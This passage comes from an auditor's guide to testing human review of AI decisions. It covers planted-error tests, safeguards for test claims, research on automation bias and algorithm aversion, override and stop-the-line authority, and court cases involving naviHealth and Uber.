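Reviewers should know before the programme starts that the insurer will plant errors, what it will record, who will see individual results and how it will use them. The auditor can still keep the dates and cases secret. The announcement may make staff more alert at first, so the auditor could wait a few weeks before counting results.

In the EU and the UK, scores linked to named reviewers are personal data, so data protection law applies to them. Consent is a weak legal basis because employees who fear for their jobs may not feel free to refuse. Employment law can add other duties. In Germany, for example, the works council has a say before an employer introduces software that monitors staff. The insurer needs local legal advice before it plants any claims in the queue.

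Many organisations will want to use the scores to discipline reviewers. EU rules require extra training for airport screeners whose TIP score falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores. In the last half-year that Buser and colleagues studied, about 82% of screeners had seen too few projected threats for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. Penalising a reviewer for a score based on three planted claims would be far harder to defend.

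If the insurer punishes only missed errors, reviewers can protect themselves by overriding more often, and customers will get wrong decisions as a result. The EDPS checklist says that failures should lead to "systemic reviews, not scapegoating". For a first audit, the insurer could give management only team results and let each reviewer see their own. A very low individual score could lead to a longer test or a conversation about workload, but any disciplinary case would need evidence from the reviewer's real decisions.

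### Protecting customers and the public

The EDPS recommends planted anomalies only where the test does not harm operators' performance or affect individuals. Changing the AI's recommendation on a live claim would fail that condition if a reviewer accepted the altered recommendation and the insurer refused a valid claim. Copies of closed claims are safer, if nothing links them to the customer's account.

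The insurer needs two independent blocks on planted claims, one in the payment system and one in the system that sends letters. The auditor first tests both with a few dummy claims. At the end of each day, someone compares the list of planted claims with the payments and letters that the blocks stopped. If any claim got through, the test stops until the insurer has corrected the error and found the cause.

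Reviewers may also act outside the software, for example by phoning the plumber named in a planted claim's report about a contradiction they noticed, so the contact details should lead to the audit team. Planted claims must stay out of the management statistics and the data used to retrain the model. At six minutes each, 120 planted claims take 12 of the 2,400 hours available for review that month. This delays real customers only slightly, but it is a reason not to plant thousands.

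Other kinds of review need their own safeguards. A planted job application should not take an interview slot from a real candidate. A dangerous command planted in a coding agent's approval requests should run only in an isolated test environment, where approving it can do no damage. If an AI company plants a threatening conversation among those its staff read, it must stop any resulting referral from reaching the police. It should also make the text no more graphic than the test requires, because the reviewer will believe it is real.

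## How reviewers perform in experiments when the AI is wrong

Reviewers at the invented insurer caught half of the planted errors. To judge whether that is poor, an auditor can compare it with experiments in which researchers knew the AI was wrong and counted how often people accepted its output.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were experienced physicians. An AI system recommended an answer for each recording. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its answers to be right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second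 ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

With the AI's recommendations, participants classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly but only 58% of the last ten. The last ten recommendations were all wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be correct only by rejecting the AI's answer, which means they caught 58% of its errors.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 did. An organisation should therefore not count on its reviewers to report that a model has deteriorated. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may notice more easily because they can monitor many cases at once.

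Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept advice. Deciding first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

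Among participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer, first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, so some participants must have switched from correct answers to the AI's wrong ones. They also lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves rather than the AI.

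The AI got worse in the same order for every participant, and far faster than most real systems would. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. They cannot separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice, although unaided answers to the same mismatched recordings did not become much less accurate.

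### Better than the AI, or no worse than the person

Schlicker and colleagues propose counting oversight as successful if a person working with the AI does either better than the AI alone or no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants did not do better than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. In the other three blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided.

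The first criterion is easy to meet when the AI is weak, since a reviewer who gets even one recording right beats a system that gets none right. With a strong AI, the second criterion becomes the easy one. Suppose the insurer's reviewers would decide 90% of all claims correctly without the AI. With it, 96.1% of decisions are correct, so review passes the second criterion by 6.1 percentage points. But the AI alone is right 96% of the time, so review passes the first criterion by only 19 fewer errors a month.

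Neither result shows how reviewers perform on the 960 claims the AI gets wrong. On those claims, seeing the recommendation cuts the accuracy of the insurer's reviewers from 80% to 50%, so they fail the second criterion. An auditor should therefore apply that criterion separately to the wrong outputs, and should make the organisation choose its overall criterion before it sees the results.

In the heart-sound experiment, participants scored about nine points less than the AI alone in the first block, when it worked well, and 58 points more in the last, when it was completely broken. If a system were always in one of those two states, review would raise average accuracy only if the system was broken more than about 13% of the time. For a system that rarely breaks down, review would need a justification other than average accuracy, such as catching a few errors that do exceptional harm.

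### Why a catch rate needs an unaided baseline

The clearest comparison of aided and unaided work is a July 2026 study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, readers' median detection rate was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

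Readers dealt with false alarms better when they had the tool, correctly clearing 39% of the 14 healthy cases it had wrongly marked, up from 21% without it. The harm came from the missing marks, and eye-tracking showed that readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it gives the insurer's auditor a reason to plant omissions, such as an AI summary that leaves out a notice cancelling the policy, as well as wrong statements.

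A baseline can also show that a reviewer who agrees with a wrong AI answer may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Random assignment determined whether the doctor saw the AI's suggestions or the software only recorded them in the background.

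When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 39% where the doctor could not. Hard cases can lead doctors and software to the same wrong answer, so only the 17-point difference can count as evidence of over-reliance, and it was not statistically significant. Overall, the AI helped doctors, who included a correct diagnosis among their answers (up to three) in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the system.

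### Wrong labels and wrong diagnoses

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, *PLOS Digital Health*, July 2026) tested in two online experiments whether doctors learn from patients' outcomes that an AI system is unreliable. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because both groups recovered at the same rate.

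| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0 to 100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
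| Correct judgement for both | 50 | 0 |

Following the labels made them harder to disprove. A doctor who treated 89% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients left only about three untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. Claims reviewers seldom get such feedback, so they have even less to learn from.

In the second experiment, doctors thought that a useless treatment worked. This error cannot all be attributed to the AI, because people often make it when most patients recover anyway, and every doctor in the experiment saw labels. The effect of the labels is the roughly 20-point gap between the two groups of patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who knew nothing about the disease may have had good reason to defer to the AI at first.

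In Experiment 1, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how closely they followed the labels. A staff survey about trust in AI is therefore a poor substitute for testing how closely reviewers follow its outputs.

Language models can mislead doctors with a plausible diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

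In one trial, doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

People may be misled just as easily by a human adviser as by an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. This is another reason to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second.

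### Whether experience protects reviewers

The best-known figures on reviewer experience come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard BI-RADS categories, which help doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

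| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. They resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced group, but still chose the wrong category in more than half of those cases. None of the radiologists read the images without AI suggestions, so image difficulty and the benefit of correct suggestions could account for part of the gap between the columns.

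Schlicker and colleagues found in 2026 that experience made no difference. But only 11 of their participants were experienced physicians, and only about one in ten worked in cardiology. Experience in another specialty, such as anaesthesia, may do little to help someone recognise a heart murmur.

Other results support that explanation. In *The importance of clinical experience in AI-assisted corneal diagnosis*, wrong AI diagnoses reduced accuracy among trainees and among eye doctors who were not corneal specialists, but not among corneal specialists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation with written breast-imaging cases, also reports that more advanced training was strongly protective. Vinas and colleagues tested doctors on an invented disease, so that all of them were novices, and found the same pattern as in their earlier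 study of the general public.

Together, these findings support choosing reviewers who know the particular kind of case well. An auditor should not assume that senior staff will catch more errors outside their own field. At the insurer, someone with 20 years in motor claims may be no better than a new colleague at spotting a wrong recommendation about a burst pipe.

### Reviewers who override correct output

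Participants in the heart-sound experiment also made the opposite mistake, rejecting recommendations that were correct. Accepting every recommendation in the first block would have given them a score of 90%, but they scored 81%. They must therefore have rejected at least 9.5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they also caught some of its errors. At the insurer, rejecting correct answers at that rate would create about 2,190 wrong decisions a month, more than twice as many as the AI makes on its own.

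Experts may be especially prone to rejecting correct AI advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* examined how doctors used AI to assess Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, doctors disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. A correct suggestion led them to fix an initial mistake in only about 8% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even when the AI's suggestion matched it.

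Doctors working with AI have also scored lower than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors on six complex written cases and gave some of them access to GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors with GPT-4 scored lower than the model alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

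Medical Economics cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments that found a similar pattern. Combining people with AI improved results where the people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform the AI alone. The JAMA essay that Medical Economics summarises attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, which about three quarters of studies on the subject have found. Most of the medical evidence comes from simulated cases, and average accuracy does not show whether people prevented the most harmful errors.

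In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people correct a discriminatory system. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how an applicant they chose had performed in an earlier task.

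About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which system they had and warned the second group that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally often. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

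The overrides did not stop the discrimination. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women, but those using the generic AI favoured men and disadvantaged Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, because participants still followed their own preferences. An auditor should therefore compare outcomes for different groups before and after review.

In follow-up interviews, 13 participants put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

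### How the proposed remedies performed

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help reviewers catch a larger share of the AI's errors in the heart-sound experiment, so an auditor should not treat that step as proof of effective review. But if the insurer's software saved each reviewer's first decision, the auditor could count how often reviewers abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often they used the AI's answer to correct a mistake. Schlicker and colleagues add that deciding first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes longer.

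Explanations have not reliably helped reviewers reject wrong AI outputs. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors often kept or worsened their answers after seeing a biased answer from a language model, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. The estimates were very imprecise. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even when told how the algorithm worked. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, note that explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

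Warning reviewers about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained doctors. They worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating from three other language models, shown with a coloured traffic light. Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

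The trial cannot show which of the two cues helped. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested a different way to adjust doctors' trust, which did not improve their accuracy. The doctors received no warning that they were trusting the system too much, and they overestimated its accuracy by about 30%.

The traffic light could also fail in practice. Other models may easily detect errors that researchers insert but miss a model's natural mistakes because they share the same weaknesses. A green light on a wrong answer might then make reviewers even less careful. If the insurer introduced such a signal, the auditor should plant some errors that receive a green light and report separately how often reviewers catch them.

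The evidence on training is incomplete. Doctors in Pakistan were still misled after the 20-hour course, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) quotes Vinas saying that training in critical thinking has reduced people's tendency to see causes where there are none. None of these experiments tested the training that the EDPS recommends, in which reviewers practise on the system's own failures.

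The insurer could test the training by giving it to ten randomly chosen reviewers first and the other ten later. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 70%, it would need about 93 planted errors in each group. At five planted errors per reviewer a month, that would take about two months, or longer if reviewers differ widely in ability.

### From the laboratory to the review queue

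*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* identified 13 studies that separated correct from incorrect AI advice, and in these studies incorrect advice often reduced diagnostic performance. The direction of this effect is the finding most likely to hold at work. Its size is much less certain, because working conditions differ from those in experiments in ways that could raise or lower the share of AI errors that reviewers catch.

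Experiments usually contain far more AI errors than a working system produces. The advice was wrong in 30% of cases in the main mammography test by Dratsch and colleagues, and in half of the cases given to the doctors in Pakistan who received flawed advice, compared with 4% at the insurer. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers at work may catch a smaller share than these participants did. Fatigue and competing tasks could lower that share further.

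On the other hand, participants often lacked information they would normally have. The heart-sound participants could not examine the patient, and the doctors treating an invented disease had no medical history to consult. A claims reviewer can open the file, phone a plumber or ask a colleague. Real decisions also have consequences, which may make people more careful. Human review sometimes works outside the laboratory. The Parliament Magazine article mentions child-welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

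Published catch rates are therefore poor pass marks. The insurer's 50% catch rate is close to the 58% in the last heart-sound block and better than the radiologists' results when the AI's suggestions were wrong, but those participants were doing different tasks. It is more useful to compare the insurer's reviewers with their own accuracy on similar claims without AI.

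## Testing whether reviewers can override the system

A reviewer may recognise that a recommendation is wrong and still let it pass. Four obstacles can cause this, and an auditor has to test for each separately, because a reviewer with a working override button may still not use it if doing so means losing a bonus.

| Obstacle | Example at the invented insurer | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No formal authority | Reviewers may not override large claims | Compare job descriptions, delegations and reporting lines with real decisions |
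| No working control | The override saves, but the refusal letter still goes out | Perform an override and a full stop in a safe setting, and time both |
| Disagreeing costs more than agreeing | Accepting takes one click, overriding takes a long form | Compare effort, appraisals and missed targets |
| Later reversal | Supervisors restore the AI's recommendation | Trace a sample of overrides to the final outcome |

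### Formal authority

The auditor starts with the documents that give reviewers their powers. Under the EDPS checklist, the task description should say explicitly that the operator can override the system. The ICO expects reviewers' reporting lines to appear in their job descriptions and in the organisation's overall structure.

A reviewer's job description may grant a power to override that is limited by the financial delegation, which sets how much money each grade of staff can commit. Suppose the insurer lets reviewers override the AI only on claims up to $5,000, and 30% of the AI's errors concern larger claims. Reviewers then have no authority over 288 of the month's 960 wrong recommendations. Reviewers may also be able to change a decision in only one direction, like the Spanish police officers who could raise a VioGén risk level but not lower it. The auditor should therefore check separately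 whether reviewers can change a refusal to a payment and whether they can do the reverse.

Some people are appointed to oversee a system but have no power to change how it is used. The EDPS describes how Ofqual, England's exam regulator, used an algorithm in 2020 that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. An auditor can check for this problem by asking for one example of an objection that changed a result.

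To check whether staff understand the rules, the auditor can show the same disputed claim to a reviewer, a supervisor and a manager, and ask each who makes the final decision. If they name different people, the insurer probably lacks the documented tie-breaker that the EDPS checklist calls for.

### A working override and a working stop

The auditor next asks ordinary reviewers to override the AI's recommendations on about 20 dummy claims, covering every claim type and both directions. The payment and letter systems are blocked, as in the planted-error test. The auditor times each override and then checks what the blocked systems would have sent, because the review screen might confirm all 20 overrides while the 18:00 batch still bases its letters on the AI's original recommendations.

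An override corrects only one decision, so if the AI starts misclassifying every burst-pipe claim, someone has to halt the system. The EDPS checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, which gives operators formal power to pause or halt the entire system without risk of reprisal when they suspect a systemic fault. The term comes from factories where any worker can stop the assembly line to keep a defect from spreading.

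In a drill, the auditor describes a fault to a reviewer and records when the reviewer asks for a stop, when the software stops issuing recommendations and whether the evening batch stays on hold. The insurer handles about 170 claims an hour, so if only a manager can stop the software and reaching that manager takes 90 minutes, the software issues about 260 more recommendations in that time.

Reviewers also need another way to process cases when they stop the system. The ICO suggests a fallback process with an agreed "stand in" time, so that developers can fix the fault. If deciding a claim carefully by hand takes ten minutes, the insurer's team could decide only 720 of the day's 1,200 claims, and the backlog would grow by 480 a day. Reviewers who know this may hesitate to stop the system unless managers have already agreed how to handle the backlog.

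A drill cannot test for reprisals, because nobody punishes an employee for taking part in one. The auditor has to look at real stops and requests to stop, and check what happened to the people who made them, including their appraisals, shifts and contract renewals. False alarms matter most, because a reviewer who suspects a fault can't know in advance whether the suspicion is right. If nobody has ever asked for a stop, the audit report should say that protection against reprisals is untested.

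### The cost of disagreeing

The auditor counts the clicks, minutes and written words that a reviewer needs to accept a claim and to override it. Overriding can reasonably take more effort, because the organisation needs a record of why reviewers disagreed. But even a small difference can matter when reviewers have a fixed target.

Suppose overriding a claim at the insurer takes four minutes longer than accepting it. The average reviewer makes 47 overrides a month. A reviewer who caught every error and made the same number of false overrides would make 71. The 24 extra overrides would add 96 minutes, enough time for 16 claims at the usual six minutes each. A reviewer who had just been meeting the target of 1,200 claims would miss it by catching every error. The auditor can look for this pressure by checking in the logs whether individual reviewers override less when they are behind target.

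The EDPS notes that operators may also hold back from overriding the system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. To test this, the auditor compares how managers treat wrong overrides and wrong acceptances. The insurer's reviewers make both mistakes in nearly equal numbers, so if personnel files contain 40 warnings about wrong overrides and two about wrong acceptances, reviewers have learned that agreeing with the system is safer.

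Appraisals are harder to compare. Reviewers who specialise in water damage may override more because the AI makes more mistakes on those claims, and may miss targets because the claims take longer. The auditor should compare people who handle the same type of claim. Separating right overrides from wrong ones also helps, because an employer can fairly mark down someone whose overrides are usually wrong.

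With 20 reviewers, a comparison of missed targets will rarely be conclusive. If six of the ten who override most missed their targets, compared with two of the other ten, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Bonus rules and managers' written comments may be better evidence.

### What happened to 60 overrides

The insurer's auditor draws 60 overrides at random and traces each by claim number to the final payment or letter. Supervisors had reversed 18 of them, and the other 42 stood. Senior examiners then decide all 60 claims again in a blind review.

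| | Override was right | Override was wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| Reversed by a supervisor | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| **All** | **31** | **29** | **60** |

Supervisors should reverse only incorrect overrides, but 12 of their 18 reversals restored an AI error. If they had picked 18 overrides at random, about nine would have been correct. The sample is too small to show that supervisors do worse than chance, because the 95% interval for the share of reversals that restored an error runs from 44% to 84%. But even a 44% share would be a poor result for a check meant to improve decisions.

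If these proportions hold for the whole month, supervisors reverse about 186 of the 480 correct overrides and 95 of the 461 wrong ones. Reviewers catch 50% of the AI's errors, but only 31% of all its errors stay corrected. The insurer ends up with about 1,032 wrong decisions, compared with 941 if supervisors had left every override alone and 960 if nobody had reviewed the claims. An audit report should therefore give both the catch rate and the share of errors that stay corrected.

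The trace does not show why supervisors reversed the overrides. They may not have opened the file, or they may have their own targets for payments. The auditor can check what the supervisors looked at, whether one supervisor made most of the reversals, and whether reviewers overrode the system less often after a few of their decisions were reversed.

### The ICO's mystery shopping exercise

The ICO's audit toolkit suggests mystery shopping, in which the reviewer receives "deliberately misleading information" after disagreeing with the AI. The toolkit describes the method in only one sentence, but the most useful reading is that the tester pushes back against a sound objection to see whether the reviewer drops it. This differs from planting an error, which tests whether reviewers notice a mistake in the first place.

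At the insurer, reviewers caught 30 of the 60 planted errors. In a repeat of that test, the software could respond to each correct override with a message that a second automated check had confirmed the refusal. The file would still contain the plumber's report that proves the refusal wrong. If reviewers then withdrew 12 of their 30 overrides, only 18 of the 60 errors, or 30%, would stay corrected.

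The auditor also needs to test the opposite case, because otherwise the most stubborn reviewers would get the best scores. In this test, reviewers who override a correct recommendation receive true information that supports it, and they should change their minds.

The exercise can damage trust, because reviewers may start to doubt genuine messages. It needs the same announcement and debrief as planted errors. The insurer should also use it rarely and never send a false message in a real colleague's name.

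### Confidential interviews and surveys

Logs do not record objections that reviewers decided not to raise. To learn about these, the auditor has to interview reviewers without their managers present, and explain clearly what will stay confidential and what the auditor might have to disclose. Former staff and contractors are worth interviewing too because they may speak more freely, although someone who left on bad terms may exaggerate.

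| Sample question | What it can reveal | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me about the last time you disagreed with the system. What happened next?" | The real route of an objection | People remember dramatic disputes better than routine ones |
| "In the past month, did you accept a recommendation you thought was wrong? Why?" | Disagreement that left no record | People may not admit it |
| "What would happen to someone who overrode twice as often as you do?" | The expected cost of disagreeing | The answer may rest on rumour |
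| "If you stopped the system and turned out to be mistaken, who would support you?" | Whether people believe the promise of no reprisals | Loyalty to a manager, or a grudge |
| "Overriding does not harm my appraisal." (agree or disagree) | Changes from one survey to the next | Some people agree with any statement, so the survey should include an opposite one |

If 12 of the 20 reviewers return a survey and three say they accepted a wrong recommendation under pressure, the true number could be anywhere from three to 11, depending on the eight who didn't answer. The auditor should report only team-wide results, because a breakdown by site or length of service could identify individuals.

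A larger organisation can use a coin toss to protect people who answer "yes". Each person tosses in private, answers "yes" after heads and tells the truth after tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal anyone's true answer. If 70% say "yes", the estimated share whose true answer is "yes" is (70% − 50%) ÷ 50%, or 40%. The margin of error is about 13 points with 200 people, but it would be about 40 points with the insurer's 20, which is too wide to be useful.

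Interviews are most useful for deciding what to investigate further. If three reviewers say that supervisors always reverse burst-pipe overrides, the auditor can trace more of those overrides. If someone describes an instruction to follow the system, the auditor can ask for the email that gave it.

### naviHealth's length-of-stay target

The best-known allegations that a company punished staff for departing from an algorithm concern naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its nH Predict tool estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. UnitedHealth renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage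 denial case*.

In 2022, case managers were told to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected, according to documents obtained by the health news site STAT and described by Ars Technica. In 2023 the target narrowed to 1%. Case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One told STAT that the company fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork.

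STAT (2023) also reported that in 2021 employees complained internally that their superiors were rejecting their efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Some of the patients still needed daily infusions to treat infections. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) adds that the target did not account for differences in patients' health. If these accounts are right, staff who disagreed with the algorithm faced serious consequences and also risked being overruled.

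Ross and Herman, the reporters behind the series, describe one patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, for whom a 3% margin is about 12 hours and a 1% margin is about four. Both are far more exact than a forecast of recovery could be expected to be. But STAT describes the 1% figure as an "overall target" in its summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, so it may have applied to an average. A case manager with 20 such patients could then have exceeded their predicted stays by a combined 3.3 days. One patient who needed four more days would have exceeded that limit, unless others left early.

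UnitedHealth rejects this account. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only medical directors make its coverage decisions, and that the tool helps staff and families plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest reply in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it, and refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors. These are physicians who, it says, apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators use the tool to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs care, but can depart from it on clinical grounds.

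The two accounts overlap more than they seem to. A coordinator could have full authority to approve a longer stay and still avoid doing so because of a target. Referring the patient to a physician on the predicted day would not itself be a denial, but it would start the process that can lead to one. The accounts also conflict directly. Records described by Ross and Herman show a naviHealth medical director citing the 16.6-day prediction when asserting that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria. This is a single case, and the patient's insurer was another company.

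An auditor with access to the data could compare predicted and actual stays before 2022, in 2022 and in 2023. The gaps would normally vary by several days. If the gaps shrank after each new target even though the tool had not changed, staff were probably adjusting stays to match the forecast.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of their claims but let two contract claims proceed, because the company's documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that the company disciplines or dismisses employees who deviate from the tool, which UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies.

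The plaintiffs also cite a Senate report that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The increase followed the introduction of nH Predict, but it does not show that the tool caused the rise or how many denials were wrong. The "90% error rate" often quoted in coverage of the case does not show either of these things. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that this figure is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

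In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce appraisal, pay and disciplinary records for care coordinators and medical directors from November 2017 onwards (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). The plaintiffs could use these records to test the allegation about discipline. The records start before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so the plaintiffs can compare how managers treated staff before and after. The order left open whether the tool decides coverage.

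No court has ruled on that question yet. Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for asking the court to certify a class of patients, and a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told both sides to propose extensions (*Minute Entry*, 1 September 2026).

### Uber's "symbolic" reviews

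The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on whether human involvement was real when it decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023, brought by drivers against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that the drivers had no personal contact with the company, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* adds that Uber told them the decisions were final and the accounts could not be reactivated.

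Uber argued that people had reviewed the algorithm's decisions. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner assisted the drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). These penalties are separate from the much larger fine imposed by the Dutch data protection authority.

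In a similar process, an auditor would count how many fraud flags reviewers had cleared and check whether the reviewers had heard the driver's side. If reviewers cleared none of 500 randomly chosen flags, then fewer than about 0.6% of flags are wrong, the reviewers are missing the system's errors, or they cannot act on them. A blind re-review of the same flags would show whether the system is that accurate.

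### Justified limits and suppression

Organisations can have good reasons to restrict overrides. Reviewers who are less accurate than the system can make its decisions worse, as happened in some of the experiments above. In the earlier invented example, only 14% of Team B's overrides were right, so requiring a competent second person to approve them would protect customers.

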